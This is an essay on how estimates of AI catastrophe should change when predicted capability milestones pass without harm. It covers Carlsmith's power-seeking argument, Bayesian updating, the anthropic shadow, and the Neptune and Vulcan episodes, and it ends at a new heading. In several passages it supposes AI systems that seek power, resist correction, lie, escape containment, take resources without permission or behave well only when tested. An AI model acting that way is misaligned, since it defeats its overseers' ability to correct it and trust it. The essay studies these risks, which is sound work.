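# How AI risk arguments should update when predicted capability milestones pass uneventfully

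## What the argument claims and what could count against it

Some researchers argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction, or leave people with no control over their own future. Many of them have tied this warning to milestones, which are capabilities, or dates for reaching them, named in advance as significant for the danger. Several milestones have passed uneventfully, meaning that AI systems reached the capability or the date went by, and the feared harm did not occur. People disagree about what this shows. Philosophers of science are familiar with the general problem, because any theory's predictions can fail, and its defenders must then decide what to give up.

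Estimates of the danger from AI differ enormously. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives the highest as 99.99 percent, from AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, and the lowest as that of Yann LeCun, founder of the company AMI Labs, who thinks a nuclear holocaust is far more likely. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, gives 10 to 20 percent and calls all such figures gut feelings. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

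On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how often prime numbers occur. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of AI safety, wrote that people had named this result in advance as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", as Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Nothing terrible followed in the next two weeks. Williams suggests that the proof may mean AI is close to the superintelligence Yudkowsky fears, or that the skill behind it may hardly extend beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. What a person who feared this milestone should now believe depends on which step of the argument for catastrophe the event affects.

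### A chain of six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, set out the argument step by step in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The paper is about what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware), which have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. And they have strategic awareness, meaning they represent with reasonable accuracy what gaining or keeping power over humans would achieve.

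He worries that because power helps with almost any objective, a system with a faulty objective would have a reason to seek power and to resist the people trying to correct it. A reactor meltdown also does a great deal of damage, but it involves no such resistance to the clean-up.

Carlsmith chose 2070 as his deadline so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the claims "falsified or confirmed". In 2021 he gave each premise a probability, assuming for each one after the first that the earlier premises were true.

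1. Feasibility, 65 percent. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. Incentives, 80 percent. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them. The missing 20 percent covers mainly a world in which collections of narrow, specialised systems do the work instead.
3. Difficulty of alignment, 40 percent. Developers find it much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
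4. Power-seeking, 65 percent. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Scale, 40 percent. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. Catastrophe, 95 percent. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

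The total is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5 percent.

Carlsmith never treated these figures as firm, and they are now out of date. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent. He also warned that people judging a later premise may fail to properly imagine that the earlier ones have come true, and that adding premises to a chain tends to lower the product. By May 2022 his own estimate was above 10 percent.

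Much of that rise did not depend on any milestone. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) explains that he soon noticed what his 5 percent estimate implied. Because he put feasibility at 65 percent, the estimate committed him to being about 92 percent confident of safety once such machines existed, and he did not expect to feel nearly that confident when he faced one. He says that new evidence may have justified part of the change, and that he may also simply have been wrong in 2021.

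The chain leaves out some dangers. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two routes to extinction. One is accidents and misuse, such as a terrorist designing a pathogen with AI's help. The other is AI systems pursuing their own goals against human interests. Carlsmith's premises describe only the second route, so a decade without AI-assisted bioterrorism would not change any of his six probabilities. Others still present the misaligned-goals route as a series of separable steps. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, has five.

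Splitting the argument into premises also shows where people disagree. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, put the same six premises to superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting world events, and Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). They were more pessimistic than Carlsmith on the first three premises, at 80, 90 and 58 percent, and far more optimistic on the last three, at 25, 5 and 40 percent. Their overall estimate was 1 percent, but multiplying their median answers gives only about 0.2 percent, so Carlsmith's warning about the method applies to them too. The forecasters were more confident than Carlsmith that powerful AI would arrive, but much less worried about it. An impressive new system would give them little reason to change their minds, because their doubts concern what happens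 after such systems exist.

### Three outcomes that look alike

People often confuse three events that bear on different premises: the capability fails to arrive on time, it arrives and no harm follows, or it arrives and some lesser harm follows.

A missed date bears on feasibility, the first premise. Suppose AI progress slows, and a reader who had accepted Carlsmith's 2021 numbers lowers that premise from 65 to 50 percent. The total falls from about 5.1 to about 4.0 percent. The other five numbers still multiply to 7.9 percent, the chance of catastrophe if APS systems can be built. If 2070 came and nobody could build one, the dated claim would be false, but the 7.9 percent would still apply to whichever later decade produced one. This is a slight simplification, because a delay also gives researchers more time to work on alignment, which could lower the probability of the third premise.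 But the delay by itself provides no evidence that alignment is easy or that AI systems won't seek power.

When the capability arrives and no harm follows, the arrival raises the risk estimate through the first premise, feasibility, while the absence of harm lowers it through the premises about alignment and power-seeking. If someone took a new system as proof that APS systems are possible, the first premise would go to 100 percent and the total would rise from 5.1 to 7.9 percent before anyone had seen whether the system behaved well. *Predictable updating about AI risk* describes the same pattern in a boat trip, where worry grows once a waterfall is certain and fades only if the fall proves small. To return the total to 5.1 percent, the absence of harm would have to lower the alignment premise from 40 to 26 percent, or the power-seeking premise from 65 to about 42 percent.

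Whether a quiet spell deserves that much weight depends on the system. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, argues that the proof should make people expect further capabilities sooner but not think doom more likely. One of his reasons is that Claude has become trustworthy enough for its user to leave it working alone for weeks. In Carlsmith's terms, Snider raises the probability of the first premise and lowers that of the third. The evidence for lowering the third is real but modest, because a misaligned system with nothing to gain by doing otherwise would also work diligently on a theorem. Carlsmith cautioned in 2021 that good results on every test may reveal less about a system's objectives than its developers would like, particularly if the system can tell what they are testing for.

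A milestone may also pass uneventfully because the system could not have done the predicted harm. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that today's systems are not capable of making humanity lose control. If that is right, both people who worry about a takeover and people who don't should have expected none this year, so its absence gives little support to either view. But if those who worry say at every level of capability that the system was not yet capable of the harm, they can be accused of holding a theory that nothing could count against.

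Lesser harm is harder to interpret, because it can make one premise more probable and another less probable. Carlsmith uses the term "warning shots" for cases in which fairly weak but strategically aware systems lie to people, break out of contained environments or get access to resources without permission. Such behaviour makes the alignment premise more probable, since it shows that the developers' methods did not produce the system they wanted. Carlsmith excludes the false statements of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, arguing that the most worrying kinds of misbehaviour require a system that understands its own situation.

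The power-seeking premise sets a much higher bar, $1 trillion in damage. That is roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which Carlsmith puts at about $160 billion, so an AI incident could be the worst so far and still fall far short. The significance of a smaller incident depends on how people respond. If developers find the cause and remove it, the probabilities of the premises about power-seeking and scale should both fall. If they just penalise the visible symptom, they may teach a system to avoid only the lies that people would detect, and the next quiet year would then be misleading. Carlsmith expected a good number of warning shots before any trillion-dollar failure, and the chance that people would respond to them adequately was one of his main reasons for going no higher than 65 percent on the fourth premise. A small, contained incident is therefore about as consistent with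 his picture of a future that goes well as with his picture of one that goes badly.

### Core claims, assumptions and evidence

Three terms from the philosophy of science and probability theory help explain how an uneventful milestone affects a theory. A core claim is the main claim a theory is meant to defend, such as a host's claim that a friend is punctual. An auxiliary assumption is a further assumption needed to get a testable prediction from the core claim. To predict that the punctual friend will arrive by seven, the host has to assume that the trains are running. Disconfirmation is evidence that makes a claim less probable, whether or not it refutes it. If the friend hasn't arrived by half past seven, that disconfirms the host's claim without disproving it.

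How strongly an observation counts against a claim depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If punctual people are half an hour late on one evening in twenty, and unpunctual people on ten in twenty, the ratio is one tenth, and the host has good reason to doubt that the friend is punctual. During a rail strike everyone is late, so the ratio is close to one and the host learns almost nothing about the friend.

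The core claim of people who warn about AI is that advanced AI is likely to cause catastrophe. That claim alone implies nothing about the two weeks after an AI proves a theorem. Expecting trouble that soon requires auxiliary assumptions, for example that a system able to prove the Riemann hypothesis will also make plans in the wider world, recognize that power is useful and have some way to get it. If no trouble comes, the core claim or at least one of the assumptions is doubtful, but logic alone can't determine which. A defender may reasonably drop an auxiliary assumption, but doing so only to save the core claim, without predicting anything new, is an ad hoc repair.

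Most of the public dispute over AI risk seems to concern assumptions of this sort. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to extract the reasoning behind 209 conclusions about existential risk that guests had voiced on the Lex Fridman podcast, and compared the optimistic conclusions with the pessimistic ones. The two sides disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, and seldom about present facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, agree on the current state of the technology but disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. The study covers only what guests said on one podcast, which need not match their private reasons. If the findings hold more widely, both camps can accept the present fact that a milestone passed uneventfully without changing their views, unless they committed beforehand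 to different expectations about it.

Even where expectations differ, the difference can be tiny. Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* compares two theories about arms deliveries to Ukraine. Under the first, each new type of weapon carries a 2 percent chance that Vladimir Putin launches a tactical nuclear weapon, and under the second the chance is zero. A delivery that passes without a launch has a likelihood ratio of 0.98 for the first theory, which is barely any evidence against it.

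Yudkowsky's reaction to the Riemann proof has a similar structure. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Yudkowsky compares the result to uranium enriched to 15 percent, short of weapons grade, and says the danger lies in what the same methods could do for AI research. Someone who holds that view would consider a quiet fortnight after the proof almost as likely as someone who sees no danger would.

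## How far a quiet milestone should lower the estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, gives the size of the change that a quiet milestone calls for. The rule is simplest with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 20 percent means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Then:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

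A safe system never causes a catastrophe, so when none has occurred, the likelihood ratio of dangerous to safe is the probability that a dangerous system would have gone that long without causing one.

### A steady yearly risk

Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI systems at the present level are dangerous, and that dangerous systems would have a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any one year. A quiet year then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7, which lowers the odds from 0.25 to 0.175, a probability of about 15 percent. A second quiet year lowers the estimate to 11 percent, and a third to 8 percent. After nine quiet years, it would be 1 percent.

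The size of the update depends almost entirely on the 30 percent chance of catastrophe per year. If dangerous systems caused a catastrophe in only one year out of a hundred, three quiet years would lower the same person's estimate from 20 percent to 19.5. Astral Codex Ten gets a similarly small change for the two theories about arms deliveries to Ukraine. After three deliveries without a nuclear launch, someone who started with even odds should still give a probability of 48.5 percent to the theory that each delivery carries a 2 percent risk.

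So one person may lower their estimate by more than half over three years while another barely changes theirs, and both may have reasoned correctly. But their initial warnings must have differed. At the start, the person with the 30 percent figure put the chance of catastrophe in the coming year at 6 percent, while the person with the 1 percent figure put it at 0.2 percent. Anyone who claims that disaster is close should therefore count a quiet year as substantial evidence against that claim.

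*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast AI development should go, defines the hazard rate as the chance per month that people irreversibly lose control over AI, given that they haven't lost it yet. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, and the probability of catastrophe within that year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The paper also distinguishes the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world from the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. A year in which millions of people use a new model without disaster is evidence about the first danger, but only weak evidence about the second.

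An estimate can also fall just because time passes. A reader commenting on *Predictable updating about AI risk* imagines a 1 percent chance of doom every year until 2050 and none afterwards. With 24 years to go, the total risk is about 21.4 percent, and a year later it is about 20.6 percent. The person who holds this view has fewer dangerous years left but is no more confident in AI than before.

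### Danger that starts at a higher level

The threshold hypothesis is the view that danger begins only above some level of capability, so quiet below that level is weak evidence of safety. Including this hypothesis in the estimate requires three possibilities instead of two. In the table below, the probability of quiet is 0.2 if the system is dangerous from the present level, and 1 under the other two possibilities.

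| Hypothesis | Before | Probability of quiet | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous from this level | 10% | 0.2 | 2% |
| Dangerous only at a higher level | 20% | 1 | 22% |
| Safe | 70% | 1 | 76% |

The probability of danger of either sort falls from 30 to about 24 percent. But the probability of "dangerous only at a higher level" rises slightly, because some of the probability lost by "dangerous at this level" moves to it and the rest goes to "safe". However long the quiet lasts at this level, the total probability of danger can't drop below about 22 percent.

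This is legitimate only if the person gave "dangerous only at a higher level" its 20 percent before the milestone. Someone who had put the whole 30 percent on danger from the present level should, by Bayes' rule, drop to about 8 percent after the same quiet milestone. Staying at 30 by announcing that the danger must start later would be an ad hoc repair. The two people may sound alike after the event, since both now say that the real danger lies ahead, and only a record of their earlier estimates can distinguish them.

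Even a person who did commit to a later threshold can't appeal to it indefinitely. Suppose the 30 percent consists of 10 percent for each of three successive levels, and AI systems pass all three quietly, with the same 0.2 probability of quiet if a level is dangerous. The total falls to 24 percent after the first level, 17 after the second and 8 after the third. Each drop is larger than the last because fewer levels remain where the danger could start. A person whose estimate stays flat through all three must be adding new, higher levels.

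*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying agreements to restrain AI, models a period of rapid AI progress in which most of the danger comes late. With no effort to slow development, the probability of catastrophe over the whole period is 75 percent, and three quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of the growth in capability, which lasts three months. If the model is right, the first half still has about a 71 percent chance of passing quietly. Someone who began with even odds between this model and no danger at all should, after a quiet first half, assign the model a probability of about 41 percent. Because the model puts the chance of catastrophe in the remaining three months at about 65 percent, the person's overall estimate drops from 37.5 to 27 percent, a real reduction but not enough to justify relaxing. The 75 percent is an assumption, which *Risk Ceilings and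 Development Deadlines* traces to a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

Sceptics sometimes lower their estimates far more than an uneventful record justifies. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, starts from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that would improve themselves at an accelerating rate. El Louadi argues that sixty years without sustained self-improvement or strategic misalignment require "a Bayesian update" towards scepticism about near-term catastrophe. The update is in the right direction, but most of those years add almost nothing to it. Nobody on either side expected a computer of 1975 to take over the world, so the likelihood ratio for that year, and for most of the others, is practically 1. Only the few years with capable systems provide much evidence, and the record that El Louadi examines in detail covers just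 2023 to 2025. The absence of self-improvement is also evidence mainly about Carlsmith's first premise, that the dangerous kind of system can be built by 2070, and much less about how such a system would behave.

El Louadi also rejects the threshold hypothesis. He points out that the performance of AI models has improved smoothly with computing power and data, across more than six orders of magnitude. This is a fair argument against expecting abilities to leap overnight. It has less force against a threshold for danger, because abilities that improve smoothly can still cross such a threshold at a particular moment.

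### Alarm and reassurance have to balance

In 1631 the priest Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld described how courts condemned accused witches. A wicked life proved guilt, and so did a good one, since witches pretend to be virtuous. A prisoner's fear proved guilt, and so did her calm. Yudkowsky, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, uses the trials to introduce a theorem that the judges violated. Take every estimate a person might hold after looking at the evidence, weight each one by the probability of ending up there, and the average must equal the estimate the person holds now. If D is the claim that a system is dangerous and E is some event that would be a warning, then

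P(D) = P(E) × P(D given E) + P(no E) × P(D given no E)

Suppose the estimated chance that a system is dangerous is 20 percent. A warning event, such as testers catching the system copying itself to another computer, has a 50 percent chance of happening if the system is dangerous and a 10 percent chance if it is safe. The overall chance of the event is then 18 percent. The estimate rises to about 56 percent if the event happens and falls to about 12 percent if it doesn't. Weighted by their chances of 18 and 82 percent, the two results average to the original 20 percent.

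Anyone who would be alarmed by the event must therefore be somewhat reassured when it doesn't happen. How much depends on how likely they thought the event was. If the two probabilities were 0.02 and 0.004, seeing the event would still raise the estimate to 56 percent, because the ratio between them is still five to one. But a period without it would lower the estimate only to 19.7 percent. Someone can consistently be very alarmed by the event and barely reassured by its absence, as long as they think it is unlikely even if their theory is true. But they can't consistently say their theory made the event likely if it happens and unlikely if it doesn't.

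In 2018 Carlsmith overheard someone who worried about AI openly break this rule. The speaker would accept empirical arguments for concern but "only a priori arguments for comfort", meaning arguments from reasoning alone. *Predictable updating about AI risk* treats the remark as a mistake but concedes that some dangers may give little warning and that things can look fairly fine just before they go badly wrong. Carlsmith expects people to find clues about most dangers if they look hard enough, so a long search that finds none should lower the estimate of risk somewhat.

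The theorem applies to sceptics too. Carlsmith uses it to show that the chance a person gives to their estimate ever growing to x times its present size can be no more than 1 in x. Someone at 1 percent who saw a better than even chance of later reaching 2 percent would have an expected future estimate above 1 percent, which the theorem rules out. He applies the limit to the philosopher David Thorstad, who once put the risk at one in five million. To hold that figure consistently, Thorstad must see at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever meeting evidence that would raise it above 0.2 percent. At the other extreme, a person at 99.99 percent, the figure Axios gives for Yampolskiy, must see at most a 1 percent chance of ever coming down to 99 percent. Both are bold predictions about one's own future beliefs, and a single surprising year can count against either.

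People can still reasonably guess which way their estimates will move. In 2023, Carlsmith imagined someone 80 percent confident that GPT-6, then a hypothetical model, would be "scary smart". That person puts the chance of doom at 50 percent if it is and 10 percent if it isn't, which makes 42 percent overall. The estimate has an 80 percent chance of rising by 8 points and a 20 percent chance of falling by 32, so the expected change is zero. The person can predict a rise, but only a small one. If GPT-6 turns out as impressive as expected and the estimate goes to 80 percent, either other evidence has come in or the original 50 percent was wrong.

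A car journey follows the same pattern. In an example Carlsmith credits to his colleague Katja Grace, a driver plans to leave at three o'clock, with a 10 percent chance that the trip will fall through. The probability of an accident that day rises slowly as three o'clock approaches and nothing stops the trip. Once the car is moving, the probability declines with every safe mile, since less of the road is left. For AI, the hours before departure correspond to years in which progress continues and no obstacle appears. Another example from a reader, posted under the essay, shows that someone who thinks AI will either stall or kill everyone should become more worried with each such year.

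If a person thinks the whole idea of AI risk is mistaken, their estimate of the risk should generally drift down over time. Carlsmith compares them to a scientist who doesn't believe in God, and who should become very slightly more confident in that view every moment that God fails to appear in a tower of flames. A sceptic who instead becomes steadily more worried, while AI develops much as they predicted, probably started with too low an estimate. Carlsmith says it's better to admit that mistake than to keep the estimate low for the sake of consistency.

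### The anthropic shadow

All of these calculations count survival as evidence. Some people object that it can't be, because nobody can observe their own extinction. *We live in the luckiest timeline*, an online essay from November 2025, applies this objection to the whole debate about existential risk, including AI. It argues that people can draw "basically zero insight about the probability of existential risks" from having survived, since they would find themselves alive whether humanity had been moderately or fantastically lucky. If that were right, the person in the first example should have stayed at 20 percent through any number of quiet years.

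The academic source of the idea is a paper about asteroids, supervolcanoes and similar natural hazards. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, consider a supervolcanic eruption that has a 50 percent chance of happening in a given million years and leaves humanity a 10 percent chance of survival. Among all the histories in which humans are still alive at the end, only 1 in 11 contains an eruption:

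(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1/11

Survivors who read the geological record at face value would therefore put the chance at about 9 percent, when it is really 50, an underestimate by a factor of 5.5. The factor is larger for deadlier events. For events certain to wipe out humanity, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence" in estimates from history. They call the unobservable part of history the anthropic shadow. They list AI among human-made risks but did not extend the calculation to it. They note that deep history is generally of little use for assessing human-made risks.

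Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out the evidence from humanity's survival. Suppose the record covers eleven such periods and contains one eruption. Humanity is about 280 times as likely to survive all eleven if the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 11 rather than 1 in 2. Given that humanity survived, a record with one eruption is about four times as likely under the higher chance, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues noticed. Together, the two pieces of evidence favour the lower chance by about 72 to 1. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel when the record is long enough, so survivors can take the observed frequency of eruptions at face value. In his view, the original argument neglects the base rate, the same mistake a doctor makes when interpreting a test result without considering how common the disease is.

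To address the feeling that survivors are in a special position, Thomas invents two characters. Jack lives on Earth after many generations without a fatal eruption. Jill lives on Mars, in no danger, and studies Earth's history. Unlike Jack, Jill could have discovered that Earth was dead. But they know the same facts about how often Earth's volcanoes have erupted, and nobody doubts that Jill can learn from them. The only extra thing Jack knows is that he is Jack, which has no bearing on volcanoes. So Jack should reach the same estimate as Jill.

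People who find the shadow persuasive may be thinking of a fishing net with six-inch holes, which can't catch small fish and so gives no evidence about them. Thomas points out that this depends on why the net has big holes. If someone made it to catch every fish in the pond, the big holes are a sign that the pond has no small fish. Similarly, the fact that humanity has lasted long enough for anyone to ask the question is a sign that the danger was low.

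Thomas's conclusion assumes that people should match their confidence to known chances in ordinary situations, even when the outcome affects how many people will ever exist. Some philosophers dispute this. The essay *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* applies both leading theories of how to reason in such cases to an example in which the Cold War had either a 99 percent or a 10 percent chance of ending in extinction, with the two possibilities equally probable at the start. The self-sampling assumption tells people to reason as if they were a random observer from whichever world exists. The self-indication assumption also makes worlds with more observers more probable from the outset. The essay finds that after survival both theories give odds of 90 to 1 for the lower risk, the same odds that Bayes' rule gives without any special treatment of observers.

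The critics seem to me to have the better of this, and their conclusion is modest.

Survival lowers the estimate by the ordinary amount, so the person in the threshold example should go from 30 to 24 percent, but survival does not show that the next level of capability is safe.

### Near misses and smaller accidents

Even if the anthropic shadow (the bias that arises because we can only observe histories we survived) hides evidence about extinction, it hardly hides events that leave most people alive. Nuclear accidents, for example, have left plenty of evidence. *Near-misses, close calls, and early warnings*, an introduction to a collection of articles on these accidents, counts 32 officially recognised "Broken Arrows", the Pentagon's term for its worst nuclear weapons accidents, and some unexploded bombs still lie off American coasts.

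*We live in the luckiest timeline* lists 42 nuclear close calls and 57 laboratory leaks as signs of extraordinary luck. A commenter answers that no nuclear incident on the list would have killed more than a quarter of humanity. The essay's author replies, correctly, that even a partial catastrophe leaves fewer people to observe its aftermath, but the effect is small. If three quarters of humanity would survive, replacing the 10 percent chance of survival in Ćirković and colleagues' formula with 75 percent reduces the factor from 5.5 to about 1.2.

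A discussion under the essay *Nuclear war anthropics* makes a related point. A nuclear war could destroy most of the United States and the Soviet Union and still leave people alive elsewhere. Those survivors would remember the war, so the fact that nobody remembers one is informative, even to someone who draws no conclusions from the absence of extinction.

Ćirković and colleagues suggest extrapolating from smaller impact craters to reduce the bias in the record of large ones, though they warn that it is unclear where to start. The method works only for dangers that come in different sizes, as asteroids do, and not for a physics experiment that would destroy either the whole planet or nothing. Much of Carlsmith's argument about AI concerns events that people would live to record, so the absence of such events is ordinary evidence. His fourth premise requires $1 trillion in damage, which nearly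 everyone could survive, and even a permanent loss of power to AI might leave people alive to notice it.

Smaller accidents can also raise the estimate even when the catastrophe hasn't happened. A commenter on *Anthropically Blind*, another essay against the shadow, imagines a game in which players toss several coins and die if every coin lands on 1. With two coins, the players don't know at first whether each is fair or always lands on 0. After a few tosses they have seen each coin land on 1, but never both at once, so they know that both are fair and that the next toss has a 1 in 4 chance of killing them. If the coins stand for two safeguards, the players have seen each one fail while the other held, and surviving so far doesn't lower the risk of the next toss.

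## Neptune and Vulcan, two attempts to save a theory with an unseen planet

Twice in the nineteenth century, astronomers had to decide whether to blame a failed prediction on a core claim or on an auxiliary assumption. First Uranus and then Mercury strayed from the orbit calculated from Isaac Newton's law of gravity. Both times the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the law and proposed an unseen planet, correctly for Uranus but wrongly for Mercury.

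### Uranus and Neptune

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, but earlier astronomers had recorded it 17 times since 1690, mistaking it for a star. No single orbit fitted all the observations. As Krajnović (2016) recounts in *The contrivance of Neptune*, an orbit calculated from the observations after 1781 didn't match the older ones, and vice versa. The error in the planet's predicted position shrank in the 1820s and almost vanished around 1830, but by the 1840s it was larger than ever.

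Alexis Bouvard, who had compiled the tables of Uranus's motion, blamed the old observations until new ones began to disagree with his tables too. Others suggested that a comet had struck the planet, that some thin medium was slowing it down, or that it had a massive moon. None of these ideas fitted the data. The remaining possibilities were that gravity worked differently so far from the Sun or that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus.

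Le Verrier would consider changing the law of gravity only as a last resort. In a June 1846 paper, which Laskar (2017) quotes in *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune*, he pointed out that astronomers had blamed the law for unexplained motions before, and that closer study had always proved them wrong. He assumed a planet about twice as far from the Sun as Uranus, based on a rule of thumb for planetary spacing, and used the errors in Uranus's predicted position to calculate where the planet had to be. On 31 August he published its orbit, mass and current position, and added that a good telescope would show it as a small disc.

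Johann Galle, an assistant at the Berlin Observatory, received a letter from Le Verrier on 23 September and searched that night with a student, Heinrich d'Arrest. They checked the stars against a new chart and found one that wasn't on it, 52 arcminutes (just under one degree) from the predicted place. In Cambridge, John Couch Adams had independently concluded that there was an unseen planet, but he published nothing until after the discovery, and his predictions differed by up to 20 degrees. The director of the Cambridge Observatory recorded Neptune during his search that summer but failed to recognise it.

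Le Verrier's success was less complete than the one degree suggests. He had calculated that the planet's average distance from the Sun was 36 times the Earth's, and insisted that it could not be less than 35. The real figure is 30. He also estimated the planet's mass at about twice its true value. Benjamin Peirce, a Harvard mathematician, called the discovery "a happy accident". Le Verrier replied that too large a mass could make up for too great a distance and still give the right pull on Uranus, but nothing could have made up for a wrong direction.

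Peirce changed his mind after he worked out Neptune's mass from the orbit of its moon, Triton. A planet of that mass accounted for the motion of Uranus, even the troublesome observation of 1690. Nobody had used Triton to make the original prediction, so its orbit was independent evidence that Neptune explained Uranus's motion.

### Mercury and Vulcan

Mercury's perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the Sun, slowly moves forward, mostly because of the other planets' gravity. In 1859 Le Verrier compared his calculations of this motion with 21 observations of Mercury crossing the face of the Sun, made between 1697 and 1848. He calculated that the other planets accounted for about 527 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), but the observed motion was 38 arcseconds greater. Simon Newcomb's improved calculation in 1882 raised the excess to 42.95, according to *Empirical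 Foundations of Relativistic Gravity*, and the modern figure is about 43.

Le Verrier considered whether Venus might be a tenth heavier than astronomers thought, which would have removed the discrepancy. But a heavier Venus would also have changed the tilt of the Earth's axis more than observations allowed. He therefore proposed a planet inside Mercury's orbit, which he later called Vulcan. He was puzzled that nobody had seen such a planet cross the Sun, so he also suggested a swarm of smaller bodies, which would be much harder to see.

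In December 1859 a country doctor named Edmond Lescarbault wrote to Le Verrier that he had seen a body cross the Sun that March. Le Verrier visited him unannounced, questioned him closely, and reported the sighting to the Academy of Sciences on 2 January 1860. Over the following years Le Verrier repeatedly announced dates on which Vulcan would cross the Sun again, and when nothing appeared he revised his calculation of its orbit. Two experienced astronomers thought they had seen an unknown planet during the solar eclipse of 1878, but the positions they reported didn't agree. Astronomers on expeditions to photograph the eclipses of 1901, 1905 and 1908 concluded from their photographs that the search was over.

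*Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) calculates that a planet with a seventeenth of Mercury's mass could not have caused the displacement on any realistic orbit. Vulcan would have needed about 1.6 times Mercury's mass, and people might have seen a planet that large in ancient times.

Other astronomers tried changing the law of gravity. In Newton's law, the force weakens with the square of the distance. Asaph Hall showed that raising the exponent from 2 to 2.00000016 would give Mercury the extra motion, as *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (2024) explains. Albert Einstein's general relativity, which describes gravity as the curvature of space and time, provided the lasting answer in 1915. It predicts Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds a century without any unseen planet.

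### What a failed prediction refutes

In 1906 the French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment can never refute a hypothesis in isolation. Worrall describes this as the most direct problem for the view, made famous by Karl Popper, that scientific theories are falsifiable. To predict the position of Uranus, astronomers needed Newton's law, but they also had to assume that they knew all the planets that mattered, that they had the planets' masses right, and that nothing else was slowing Uranus down. When the prediction failed, astronomers could conclude only that Newton's law or at least one of these assumptions was false. The mistake turned out to be the assumption that they knew all the planets, whereas in Mercury's case it was the law.

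Popper separated acceptable repairs from ad hoc ones by asking whether they make the theory more testable. Neptune clearly passes, because Le Verrier predicted a position that anyone with a good telescope could check. Vulcan also passes at first, since a planet large enough to disturb Mercury's orbit should sometimes cross the Sun or become visible during an eclipse. Popper's test therefore can't identify the true repair in advance, though it can help identify which repairs are worth investigating. Gershman (2019) uses Neptune to make a similar point to psychologists, who often treat such repairs as a flaw in human reasoning.

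The later defence of Vulcan is worse because it proposes a swarm of bodies too small to see, which would keep the pull on Mercury while removing most of the ways to check for it. Hall's exponent looks contrived but is easy to test, because the same change would apply to every orbit. It would rotate the Moon's orbit by roughly 140 extra arcseconds a century, and precise work on the Moon's motion later ruled out the exponent.

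The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that a single repair was too little to judge a theory by. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1969), he proposed judging a whole series of theories that share a core claim, which he called a research programme. Its supporters protect the core by changing the auxiliary assumptions around it. The programme is progressive if these changes lead to new predictions and some of them come true, and degenerating if the changes only account for facts that others have already found. Newtonian astronomy was progressive in 1846, when a calculation about Uranus's orbit led to the discovery of Neptune. Its attempts to explain Mercury's orbit were degenerating long before 1915.

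The main objection to Lakatos, pressed by Paul Feyerabend, is that he sets no time limit for giving up on a programme. A degenerating programme may recover, so its supporters can always ask for a few more years. The two planets show how hard it is to choose a limit. Astronomers had known since about 1800 that Uranus was not following its predicted orbit, more than forty years before Galle found Neptune. Mercury's extra motion went unexplained for 56 years. A limit of fifty years would have given the right answer both times, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

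Mayo (1996), in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, adds that Lakatos conceded that people can defend any core theory "progressively". Lakatos replied to Feyerabend that they may stay with a degenerating programme if they openly admit its poor record. This is a good rule for honesty, but it gives no criterion for when to abandon a programme.

Testing the assumptions separately can partly settle where the blame lies. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) defends Popper by arguing that auxiliary assumptions can have good or bad test records of their own. Le Verrier did something like this when he checked whether a heavier Venus would fit the tilt of the Earth's axis.

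### Dividing the blame with probabilities

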